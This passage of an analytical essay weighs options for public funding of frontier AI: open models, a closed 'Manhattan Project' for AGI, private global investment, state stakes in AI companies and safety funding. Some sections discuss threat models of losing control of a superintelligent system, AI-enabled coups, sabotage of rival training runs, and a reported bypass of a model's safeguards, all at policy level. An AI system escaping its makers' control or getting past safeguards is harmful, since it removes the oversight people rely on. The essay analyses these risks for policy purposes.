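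The economic case for subsidising the hosting of open models is weaker than the case for subsidising their training. Computing time is not a public good, and markets usually supply it, as the rush of companies to host Kimi K3 showed. Tan and colleagues reply that commercial hosting may not last and that its terms can change. That risk is smaller for a popular model with a permissive licence, because another host can take over when one drops it. It is more serious for models with few paying users, such as those for languages with few speakers. Subsidising hosting for these models is easier to defend than giving everyone free access to AI, and much cheaper.

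### What the Open Forum for AI asked for

In the United States, the Open Forum for AI called for more open models in September 2026. According to *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026), by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the group asked for more "focus, investment, and collaboration" and a new strategy. It wants universities, companies and government to work together and with partners outside technology. OSI, which leads the group's policy work, supports the call because it believes open models promote competition by lowering costs and giving users local control.

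In its 2025 letter, OFAI asked the government to invest in open data sets and in computing for universities, and to provide steady funding so that researchers could adapt to new models without waiting years for the next grant. It also asked for funding for AI that meets OSI's definition, especially in health care, education, agriculture and research. The 2026 statement also supports open-weight models, including some whose developers withhold their training data. This broader scope probably makes the coalition larger, but it allows less of the scrutiny that the letter gave as a reason for public funding.

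### Whether governments can do the work

In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Glenn Lockwood draws on experience in the AI infrastructure business to argue that advocates of public AI misunderstand how government and industry already work together. The Department of Energy and NSF have long relied on contractors to run laboratories and build supercomputers. Much of the software behind AI is already open source, and governments are free to help develop it. Lockwood's main objection is that leading AI engineers have better-paid offers elsewhere, and that a sense of public mission won't persuade them to accept less.

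Lockwood was responding to a September 2024 paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, which proposed public provision at several layers of AI, from cloud computing to models. His criticism is stronger against that paper than against the later ones, because Sieker and colleagues reject complete public ownership of every layer, and Tan and colleagues would let public money support existing non-profits. A government can also hire a company that already has the staff. In July 2026 Arcee, which has about 30 employees, began working with the Department of Energy on a model for scientific research. A contract like that fits Lockwood's preference for partnership and could still require the company to release the model.

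Lockwood makes a stronger point in separate notes on the Vanderbilt paper, arguing that a parallel public effort to train frontier models "just makes no sense" because it would cost too much even for a government. For a sense of the scale, the ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, wants several clusters of at least 10,000 leading chips. Tan and colleagues cite GPS and the Hubble telescope as proof that public bodies can produce great technology, but these are weak evidence here because neither project had to compete for engineers with private companies racing to build the same thing.

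Europe's record also supports some of Lockwood's doubts. Tan and colleagues concede that European governments split their computing time among so many national-language models that no project had enough for a frontier model. The EU has since given more than 10 million chip-hours to OpenEuroLLM, a joint effort by 20 institutions. By comparison, Arcee's main training run used about 1.6 million chip-hours (2,048 chips for 33 days), although its chips were newer and faster than many of Europe's. Even so, Tan and colleagues call the quality of the European models so far "unremarkable" beside Qwen or Kimi. These projects evidently lacked more than computing time, and a larger budget might not make up for divided effort or missing expertise.

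### Whether openness subsidises large firms

Critics of open release also say that it subsidises the companies that need public money least. They are partly right. Tan and colleagues accept that volunteers' data sets, tests and techniques often help the laboratories that train closed models, and that companies such as Meta would gain if the public paid to run open models. A company with its own data centres and millions of customers can earn more from a free model than smaller organisations can.

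This doesn't defeat the case, because a public good is open to both rich and poor. If a government barred large firms from using a model, the model would also no longer meet OSI's definition. The government could instead recover some of the money through taxes. Tan and colleagues mention lighthouses, which shipowners paid for through "light dues", as one possible template for AI.

The case for public funding is stronger when no company would otherwise pay for the work. Nvidia already develops open models and invests in start-ups that do the same, so a subsidy for another general-purpose open-weight model might only replace some of Nvidia's spending. Chip makers have little reason to pay for a documented training data set or a speech model for a language with few speakers, so public money spent on these is more likely to produce something that would not otherwise exist.

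### What the argument leaves out about AGI

Much of this case treats AI as an ordinary technology. Tan and colleagues compare it to highways, libraries, water and electricity, and do not discuss AGI. The glossary in *Public AI* defines AGI as "a theoretical form of AI". Sieker and colleagues see the race for ever more capable models mainly as a commercial contest that neglects the public's needs.

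This matters because the economic argument depends on the sign of E, the effect on everyone else. For a speech data set, E is almost certainly positive. But a sufficiently capable model could also help people cause serious harm, and that harm would spread the same way the benefits do, because anyone can copy the model freely and no one can be excluded from using it. If the harm were large enough, P + E could fall below C, or even below zero, and by the same reasoning, a government should not fund the release. A promise always to keep one fully open model near the frontier is therefore risky, because it sets no capability level at which releases would stop.

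Some supporters of open models take AGI seriously. In testimony to Congress, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described Anthropic's Mythos model as a step towards AGI and called for more American open-source AI (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). But his reason for supporting open-source AI was competition with China. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) gives the same reason for its proposal that the government make safer open-weight models a national priority.

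Advocates of public AI could answer that AGI makes public control more urgent, because a handful of companies would otherwise hold enormous power. That may well be true, but it concerns who should control the model. A government could act on this argument by building AGI in a state laboratory and keeping the weights secret.

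## The case for a closed national programme

Most people who propose a closed national programme worry less about corporate power than about another country, probably China, building AGI first. They want the state to gather money, chips and researchers into one guarded project and keep the model weights secret.

### Two proposals from 2024

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made funding such a programme the first of its 32 recommendations. It called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, referring to the secret wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", as MeriTalk reported.

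Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had published the fullest argument for a programme of this kind five months earlier in *IV. The Project*, an essay in his series *Situational Awareness*. The essay is mainly a forecast that the US government will have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because Aschenbrenner thinks no start-up can safely handle superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, calls this the largest peacetime nationalisation of industry in American history. Aschenbrenner expects something closer to defence contracting, in which AI laboratories, cloud companies and the government form a joint venture and the companies later sell civilian products.

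Congress has not created the programme, and the Genesis Mission is mainly about applying AI. The commission's emphasis also seems to have shifted. In August 2026 its vice-chair, Mike Kuiken, called a national data strategy its most important recommendation, according to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters. The commission's latest annual report, published in November, contains 30 recommendations and concentrates on AI, chips and data security, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026).

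Aschenbrenner's deadline has not yet passed, and part of his forecast looks right. He expected a frightening demonstration, such as a model that could hack critical systems, to bring in the national security agencies. In June 2026 the government did intervene over models with strong hacking abilities, but it restricted who could use them and did not start its own project.

### The argument in four steps

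The argument for a closed programme depends on four claims:

1. The first state to build AGI, or the superintelligence that may follow it, will gain a decisive advantage over all others.
2. A rival will try to build it whatever the United States does.
3. Private companies cannot keep their weights and methods from foreign spies.
4. A secure lead gives the leader time to make the technology safe.

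If the first two claims are true, a country that holds back will lose. The third means that a country relying on private laboratories may be building superintelligence for its rival. The fourth is a reply to the charge that racing is reckless.

The same reasoning rules out releasing the best models. Aschenbrenner argues that China would get American superintelligence for free, build more data centres to run it and take less care with it, and that terrorists would gain new weapons. He does support open models that lag the frontier by a couple of years, so that the benefits spread.

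He also argues that a government project would be more accountable than a private one. If superintelligence is a military technology, a chief executive should not command it, just as one should not command the nuclear arsenal. Courts, elections and a military chain of command have restrained American governments for two centuries, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". Because even the vice-president did not know about the Manhattan Project, Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm the new project's leaders.

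The worry about private power does not depend on a race to AGI. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) argues from the left that the state should seize the AI companies, partly because they are becoming embedded in the security services. Someone who agrees could still want the seized models published or the work stopped.

### How large a programme could be

Arden Berg and Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (2025) that a national project could train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations by the end of 2027. That is roughly 10,000 times the computing that went into GPT-4 and 500 times that of the largest model when they wrote. The estimate assumes that the project would pool the private sector's chips and spend as large a share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo Moon programme did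 at their peaks.

The figure comes from two methods. The first starts from the Apollo programme's peak share of GDP, 0.8%, which is now about $244 billion a year. Three years of spending at that rate, with 80% going on hardware, would buy enough chips for a 100-day training run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. This assumes that the chips do useful work 40% of the time and that each year's hardware offers 30% more computing per dollar. The second method extends the trend in Nvidia's American sales and assumes the chips are pooled. That gives the equivalent of 27 million H100s, a leading Nvidia chip of the time, which is enough for a run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

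Those chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think the government could find the power by using emergency production law to move the project to the front of the queue, since companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027.

The estimates assume ample money and political support, and are not predictions that the project will happen. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips. A thousandfold increase in scale would also take many trial runs, which money can't speed up much. The date has probably slipped, because the first method needs three years of spending that has not begun.

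Pooling existing chips would bring progress forward by about a year, out of a total gain of about two. Much of the benefit would therefore come from taking over machines that companies already use, and the public would lose whatever those machines would otherwise have done. A budget limited to new spending would omit that loss.

### Would the first to arrive win?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, describes what a decisive advantage might look like. An AI-designed cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's infrastructure would let its owner dominate other states without threatening their nuclear weapons. A system that could find every missile submarine and mobile launcher, or shoot down every missile, would remove other states' ability to retaliate.

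The leader might get there by automating AI research itself. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person, copied 10,000 times. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, it would fit a decade of development into a year.

The advantage is decisive only under conditions that Katzke and Futerman (2024) set out in *The Manhattan Trap*. The jump in military power must be very fast, because other states could catch up or intervene during a gradual rise. It must also defeat nuclear deterrence. They add that a country might gain more from spreading AGI through its economy than from building it first. This is a problem for the commission's proposal, which set AGI as the goal, because being first to AGI is decisive only if AGI quickly produces something much stronger.

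Nobody has shown that the American lead will be decisive. China's best open-weight model is only about three months behind, so the lead would have to grow quickly to matter. Aschenbrenner argues that a few months could decide a war once AI drives military research. He may be right, but relying on that argument makes this claim the most speculative of the four, and the other three matter much less without it.

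### Is China in the same race?

China is clearly competing in AI. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party alleges that Beijing uses smuggling and fraud to get advanced chips and wants control of "the full AI stack", according to ChinaTechNews's *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial* (2026). The committee was set up to scrutinise China, and its claims, even if all true, would show a drive for self-sufficiency but not a crash programme to build superintelligence.

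Another congressional investigation, by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), concluded that giving away open-weight models is a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state money, to make other countries dependent. This is nearly the opposite of a secret project, but it doesn't rule one out, because a government could do both. An American programme could also create the rival its supporters assume exists, because China would have much more reason to pool its laboratories if Congress voted trillions of dollars to beat it.

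### Can only the state keep the secret?

The advocates have a stronger case on spying. Aschenbrenner thinks that no private company could withstand a full effort by Chinese intelligence to steal its model weights. Protection would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring and physical defence of data centres, some of which only the state can provide. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further and asserts that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier laboratory in the United States.

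Even if companies can't protect themselves, the state need not merge them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, points out that the government could provide security to several companies or require it of them. A single project would have fewer systems to defend, but it would be a more tempting target, and spying on it might begin earlier. The Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union despite its secrecy.

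Guarding the weights also doesn't stop distillation, or training one model on another's answers. The House Homeland Security Committee found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models in this way. A state project could prevent distillation by letting almost nobody use its models, but then hospitals and businesses would get little from them.

### Would a lead buy time?

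A single project would have no commercial rivals at home, so it could "spend some of our lead", as Aschenbrenner puts it, for instance by delaying a training run for three months when tests look worrying. Forethought agrees that the United States could go more slowly near the end of the race if pooling chips made its lead larger.

The lead might not grow, however. China could pool its own chips, and bureaucracy or the loss of competing ideas could slow the American project. A government that had justified the project by the need to beat China could also find it hard to explain a pause. A lead would give the government the option to pause, but it might never do so if it feared that China had stolen the weights.

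### The Manhattan Trap

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that racing would be a mistake even on the advocates' main assumptions. They assume that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and want above all to survive. Even then, a state that raced would have to get past three dangers to win.

One risk of a closed national programme is war. If an American project threatens to make China's nuclear weapons useless, Chinese leaders may judge a limited attack on data centres less dangerous than waiting. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger. China might not understand what is at stake, but then there would be no race. The United States might hide its progress, which would be hard with data centres of this size. Or China might think it could win, which means that the race is close and the United States doesn't have the lead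 that was supposed to give it time for safety work. Security poses a similar dilemma, since China can keep up if it can steal the work and has more reason to attack if it can't.

Another danger is loss of control, where a system acts in ways its makers did not intend and cannot stop. A system strong enough to defeat every army would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. It would also have to improve very fast to stay ahead of rivals, which would leave little time to develop controls. People who believe in the decisive advantage therefore have more reason than sceptics to fear losing control.

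If the project survives both, its leaders will have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens that the country has over other states. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup much more likely and could end the democracy the project was meant to protect. Aschenbrenner replies that American institutions already restrain an army able to seize power. This is somewhat persuasive, but soldiers can refuse illegal orders, while a superintelligence would do so only if its developers had built it to.

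Many advocates agree that a race is dangerous but think it is unavoidable. Katzke and Futerman reply that both countries would prefer to hold back if each could trust the other to do the same. They illustrate this with payoffs, shown here for one of the two states.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

(Their paper prints the 2 and the 0 the other way round, which would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did and contradicts their explanation.) If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, it can expect 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. It should therefore hold back whenever *p* is greater than one in nine. Even imperfect inspections could give it that much confidence.

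This result depends heavily on the value of 2 assigned to racing while the rival holds back. If a state values that outcome at 9, it should hold back only if it is more than 50% confident that its rival will too. If it values the outcome above 10, it should race whatever the rival does, which is the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing usually have in mind. Katzke and Futerman would say that nobody who counted the risks of war, loss of control and a coup could value it so highly, but leaders who think their own project is safe may well do so.

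One of the paper's examples helps the advocates. In it, a government will build its own system if it sees a 10% chance of losing control of that system and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. Katzke and Futerman propose lowering the 20% through a treaty with verification. They think such a treaty is feasible because the largest training runs need huge, visible data centres, although they concede that this could change if developers learn to spread a run across many sites or need far fewer chips.

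### Sabotage as deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues also oppose a Manhattan Project, because they expect rivals to sabotage it. They call the resulting stalemate Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Any state that sought dominance, or risked losing control of its AI, would have to expect other states to disable the project before it was finished.

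A rival would begin with spying, then use insiders or hackers to spoil a training run quietly, much as the Stuxnet virus damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. If that failed, it could attack cooling systems or power stations openly and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Burying the data centre would not help much, because construction would take three to five times as long and could cost several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still get at the machines.

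Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make this stalemate safer. Each state would explain in advance what it would do and when, build its data centres away from cities, and accept inspections that distinguish ordinary AI services from a bid for dominance. They also want states to get better at cyberattacks on AI projects, so that they don't have to use missiles.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as promising but finds weaknesses in it. Sabotage would probably slow AI without stopping it permanently, and it could lead to military escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects from hackers and insiders, only the threat of missiles would remain, and that situation would be very unstable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

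Another important weakness of the nuclear comparison is that a threat deters only if the other side knows when a state will carry it out, which is much less clear with AI sabotage than with nuclear weapons. A rival may not be able to tell a dangerous AI project from a commercial one. A nuclear attack is also unmistakable, whereas a sabotaged training run can look like an ordinary failure. Hendrycks and colleagues see this as useful cover for an attacker, but it makes the threat a weaker deterrent.

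Defenders of a national project can reply that private laboratories face the same threat with less protection. Aschenbrenner also wants to reduce rivals' reasons to attack by offering other countries, including non-democracies, a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to use superintelligence against them. In return, they would give up their own projects. The offer would be more credible before the United States had a decisive advantage, because afterwards nobody could hold it to its promise.

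### One Western project or several

The government could support AGI development without merging the companies. Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that merging Western projects would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. With several projects, experts at rival projects can expose wrongdoing, and companies must sell their best systems to keep up, which gives the rest of the world access. A single project would lack both checks and would be close to the president.

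A single project would reduce racing between Western companies. But regulation could also reduce it somewhat, and competition sometimes improves safety, for example when companies look for flaws in each other's systems.

Forethought also denies that a merger is inevitable. Rising training costs favour fewer projects, but two can survive if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. The state can be closely involved without owning a laboratory. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts Aschenbrenner's forecasts about the technology but not his conclusion that the state must take over.

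The authors think that a good version of either arrangement would be much better than a bad version of the other. A central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then give several companies access to models slightly behind its best, which they could adapt and sell. Alternatively, separate companies could be required to get approval from a central body before training a much more capable model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out seven safety features for a US-run project. But under any such design, the people in charge could drop the safeguards once they had the power to ignore them, whereas competitors do not need anyone's permission to exist.

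### Control of access without a programme

No government has announced a programme like the one the commission asked for, and there is no public evidence of a secret one. A project as large as the one Berg and Ho describe would be hard to hide, though a smaller one might not be. According to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" in October 2026, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It is a task force of senior officials, including the vice-president and the treasury secretary, and does not build models.

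The US government has instead started to control who may use the models that companies build. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which created a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other partners get them. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

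Ten days later the Commerce Department went much further and ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national, including the company's own employees, from using its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both down for all customers to comply. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but argued that the method had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

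In the same month, White House offices asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first. This was the first time Washington had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. The government then let selected American organisations use Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the directive four days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Fable 5 was back on public sale by 1 July.

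The government restricted the use of finished models but provided no funding. It did not pay for a training run, choose a research goal or acquire any weights. Such restrictions cost the Treasury little, but they leave companies free to train the next model as fast as they like. Chatham House makes the same criticism, arguing that restrictions just before release do not slow frontier development. These restrictions therefore do nothing to create the lead, or the time for safety work, that a national programme is supposed to provide.

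The episode does suggest some drawbacks of such a programme. The directive cut Anthropic's foreign staff off from their own company's models, and a secure national laboratory would probably have to deny foreign staff access permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a large share of the top researchers it would need are Chinese nationals. Allies also lost access overnight. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* predicts that this will push other countries towards building their own models or relying on open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. Aschenbrenner's plan needs Britain, Japan and South Korea to pool their efforts with the United States, and they will be harder to persuade if Washington can cut them off at any time.

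## The case for leaving development to private investors

In June 2026 the US government changed who could use the most capable AI models without funding any of them. Some people want to make this division of labour permanent. The state would regulate AI developers, buy their services and perhaps hold some of their shares, while private investors would fund frontier models and bear the losses if they failed. On this view, the state should not fund the development of such models, whether open or closed.

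### What "open global investment" means

The philosopher Nick Bostrom offers the most detailed version in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025). One or more companies would develop AGI under rules set by a government, and investors from almost any country could buy shares in them. "Open" here describes only who may invest, so a company could sell shares worldwide and still keep its weights secret. Bostrom suggests only that public resentment might give such a company a business reason to offer some models free or at cost.

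In Bostrom's main example, a publicly traded American company sells shares to individuals, pension funds, charities and sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds). Rival powers such as China could also buy shares, perhaps up to 20% each. The US government could block a dangerous product or halt development, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom thinks the present arrangement already comes close to this, so the proposal is largely an argument against moving away from it.

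Bostrom's proposal does not rule out subsidies altogether. He takes no position on whether there should be one AGI company or several. If there is one, governments could help it gain a big lead with subsidies, tax breaks and rules that hold back its competitors. The version with several companies leaves out that help, so it fits the case for private funding better.

### Bostrom's comparison with state projects

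Bostrom argues that shareholding would spread ownership more widely than a nationalised American project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. If Americans, who are about 4.2% of the world's population, owned the project equally and everyone else owned nothing, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that it is 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide.

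The gap is small, and it is little evidence of how the poor would fare. Someone in Malawi with no savings would own nothing under either arrangement, while an American with no savings would own part of a national project but no shares in a private one. The estimate also assumes that AI companies are as widely owned as companies in general, although a few people control Alphabet and Meta. Bostrom's argument about taxation is better, because many governments would tax their residents' dividends and capital gains and could spend the money on people who own no shares.

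Private investment has clearer practical advantages. A national project would need enormous public funding, as would an international one modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory that European states run together, or Intelsat, a treaty organisation that built a satellite network. An international project would also need a treaty, which could take years, and secrets would be hard to keep among staff from many countries. Today's AI companies would probably resist any of these projects, but they already work under company law.

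Bostrom also expects private ownership to make a seizure of power less likely, because the company and the government could restrain each other. It is less clear that private ownership would reduce international rivalry. Foreign shareholders would have less reason to sabotage a project that they would profit from if it succeeded, but Bostrom concedes that this is not enough to make America's rivals give up their own projects. Other governments might see an official partnership as more legitimate than an American company, and might prefer a project whose profits the United States could not tax.

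### What foreign investors could rely on

Foreign investors could own much of the company without having much say. Bostrom gives an example with three classes of shares, carrying 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. The classes with more votes could be reserved for founders and for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. If 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one each, the holders of that 1% would have 91% of the votes.

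The host government could also stop the company from selling its best models abroad. When Washington barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, a foreign shareholder would have lost access to them despite still owning shares, and dividends can't replace that access for a country that needs AGI for its defence.

Bostrom suggests several ways to make it harder for the host government to seize the company, such as treaties, foreign holding companies, and data centres and weights kept abroad. In the most unusual, several countries would each hold a cryptographic key, and the data centres would run only while enough of those countries kept sending signals. But every extra country that stores the weights gives spies another target, and it is hard to imagine the US government letting foreign governments switch off a technology it considers vital to national security. The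 pressure to override these protections would also be greatest once AGI was valuable enough to be worth seizing. Bostrom's remaining safeguard is that rich and powerful shareholders would oppose a seizure, but they would probably also oppose costly safety rules, which his model needs just as much.

Bostrom uses defence contractors to illustrate how a government could supervise a private AGI company. The US government usually owns no shares in Lockheed Martin or Boeing but controls much of what they do. It is their main customer, decides who gets security clearance, places inspectors in their factories and can require them to put its orders first. AI companies have many private customers, so the government has less power over them as a buyer and must rely more on regulation. Because regulation is slow, Bostrom thinks officials might have to work inside the company or join a permanent oversight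 board. An AGI company could therefore be privately funded but closely supervised by the state.

### Does public money replace private money?

Suppose a company plans to spend $300 million on a model and the government gives it $100 million. If the company cuts its own spending to $200 million, the total doesn't change, and taxpayers have paid $100 million that shareholders would otherwise have paid. Economists call this crowding out. If the grant instead pays for equipment that makes a second project worthwhile, the company might raise its own spending to $350 million. The total is then $450 million, and the grant has "crowded in" $50 million of private money.

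Public funding is likely to crowd out private investment when the people or machines a project needs are scarce, because the subsidy then mostly moves them between projects or raises their price. It is likely to attract private investment when a grant covers a large fixed cost, when companies can't borrow enough, or when other firms can build on publicly funded discoveries.

*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) tested which effect is larger, using data on 26 industries in 26 countries from 1987 to 2009 and on about 12,500 French firms. A simple comparison could mislead, because governments may favour industries that are already growing or failing. The paper therefore looked at changes in defence research budgets, which often follow wars, terrorist attacks and elections. When a national defence research budget rises, aerospace gains far more than textiles,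 whatever the state of either industry.

They found crowding in, with a 10% rise in government funding leading to a 5% to 6% rise in the industry's own research spending. At the average levels in their data, that means $1 of public money brought in about $6 of private money. The dollar figure is that large only where private research is many times bigger than public research. In American aerospace, where the government paid for nearly half of companies' research, the same estimate implies about 64 cents for each public dollar. Among the French firms, €1 brought in €0.85, although that result is less certain statistically.

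Dimos and Pugh (2016), in *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies*, combined 52 studies and rejected the idea that subsidies crowd out private spending, but found no evidence that they attract much extra spending. According to *Information asymmetry, risk aversion and R&D subsidies*, earlier reviews indicate that 40% to 45% of estimates show crowding out or no additional spending. *Additionality or crowding out?* (2016) found that crowding out seemed more pronounced at medium to high levels of subsidy. Complete crowding out therefore seems uncommon, but a government should not count on attracting several private dollars for each dollar it spends.

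None of these results comes from frontier AI, where crowding out is probably more likely than usual. The leading developers have raised huge sums privately, so a lack of money rarely stops them. They already compete with each other for chips and engineers, and a public project to train a frontier model would have to bid against them for both.

Public funding that draws more private spending into frontier AI is no better for anyone worried about a race, because the extra spending could bring AGI sooner. Moretti and colleagues also found that public research funding in one country raised private research in the same industry abroad. They suggest this may be because governments required recipients to publish their findings, or because publicly funded research is more basic. If AI followed the same pattern, a subsidy intended to extend America's lead would also increase research by its rivals.

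These findings are not a case against public research in general. Fieldhouse and Mertens, in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, report that federal research outside defence brings large benefits to society. Such research can be worthwhile even if it attracts no private money.

### The government as a shareholder

Bostrom would welcome some state shareholders, partly because the public might resent a company owned only by private investors. The Trump administration has already acquired shares in several companies, including the chip maker Intel and US Steel. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give nine quantum computing companies just over $2 billion in grants in return for shares, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*.

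In June President Trump confirmed that officials were considering stakes in AI developers too. Under the plan they had discussed with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the company would donate shares to a fund whose profits could go to American households, so taxpayers would get shares without paying to develop a model. CTV News' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had discussed giving 5% and proposed that other American AI companies give similar stakes.

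The White House was still deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). OpenAI was therefore offering a gift to the government that controlled its next release, which was awkward even if neither side intended a bargain.

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger stake. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June, would impose a one-time 50% tax on the biggest AI companies, payable in shares. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) puts the threshold at $200 million in annual sales and judges the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress enacts it first.

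Seven commissioners, nominated by the president from a bipartisan list and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the public's shares and could block decisions they thought harmful. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that a 5% annual dividend would pay every American more than $1,000. That is consistent with the size of the fund, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion. But the fund would receive cash only if the companies paid dividends or it sold shares. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, observes that OpenAI and Anthropic both appear to have struggled to make a profit. If the fund sold shares to pay households, it would gradually give up the votes that Sanders wants the public to have.

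Sanders argues that the public deserves half the shares in AI companies because they built their models on humanity's collective knowledge. Critics quoted by The Center Square say the tax would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive work abroad. It would also break the central promise of Bostrom's model, because investors who had lost half their shares would have little reason to trust an assurance that it would not happen again. OpenAI's voluntary donation would not create that problem, unless other companies felt they had to match it.

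### How a stake would change the state's interests

A government that owns part of a closed laboratory loses money when open models force prices down. Suppose competition from open models cuts the taxable profits of American closed laboratories by $10 billion a year. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, the Treasury would lose $2.1 billion in tax even without owning a stake. A 5% stake would add about $0.4 billion to the loss, and a 50% stake nearly $4 billion. Customers might save as much as the laboratories lost, but those savings would be spread across many businesses, some of them abroad, while every household would notice a smaller payment from the fund.

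OpenAI's proposed gift would therefore change the government's finances only slightly, whereas the Sanders fund would give it a strong interest in high prices. The government could then refuse to fund open models, or restrict Chinese ones on security grounds it would otherwise find unconvincing. Zuckerman suspects that AI companies want a fund partly as insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* warns that a state with a stake in a company may become less willing to investigate it or challenge anti-competitive conduct. From the free-market side, Adam Thierer predicts "cronyism and regulatory capture" in R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration’s proposed stake in OpenAI*.

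The fund's incentive to protect the price of closed models depends largely on what else it owns. The Trusted Professional reports that the Sanders tax would also cover data centres and computing infrastructure, whose owners can profit when people run open models. The fund that OpenAI proposed in April 2026 would invest in companies that use AI as well as those that develop it, and AI users gain when models get cheaper. Norway's oil fund is much broader, with shares in thousands of companies around the world. A fund that broad would have little reason to protect the price of closed models, but one that began with donated OpenAI shares would have to sell many of them to diversify that widely.

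State ownership of AI laboratories creates a conflict over safety that a broader portfolio would not remove. The newsletter writer scenarica, in *The Shareholder's Brake*, argues that a state with shares in a bank has the same goal as owner and as regulator, which is to keep the bank healthy. An AI regulator, however, may have to hold back a laboratory's most profitable model. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, and commissioners with half the votes might manage it, but each delay could reduce the payments that made the fund popular.

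Universal Asset Owners' *When the State Joins the Cap Table* lists partial remedies, including an independent agency to hold the shares, limits on ministers' power to direct that agency, and exit rules agreed in advance. The government could also accept shares without votes, as it mostly did when it rescued banks after the 2008 financial crisis. That would keep politicians from running the company, but the state would still profit from any rule that raised the share price.

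## The case for funding safety and shared projects instead of speed

Those who favour open models, a closed national programme or private investment mainly disagree about who should build frontier models and who should hold the weights. Some people think public money should not speed up AGI, whoever builds it. They would instead fund safety research, AI for particular scientific problems, bodies that test companies' models, or a project that several states jointly control.

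The main argument for funding safety and shared projects instead of speed is that methods for controlling AI lag behind AI itself. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models, said in November 2026 that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

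### Differential technological development

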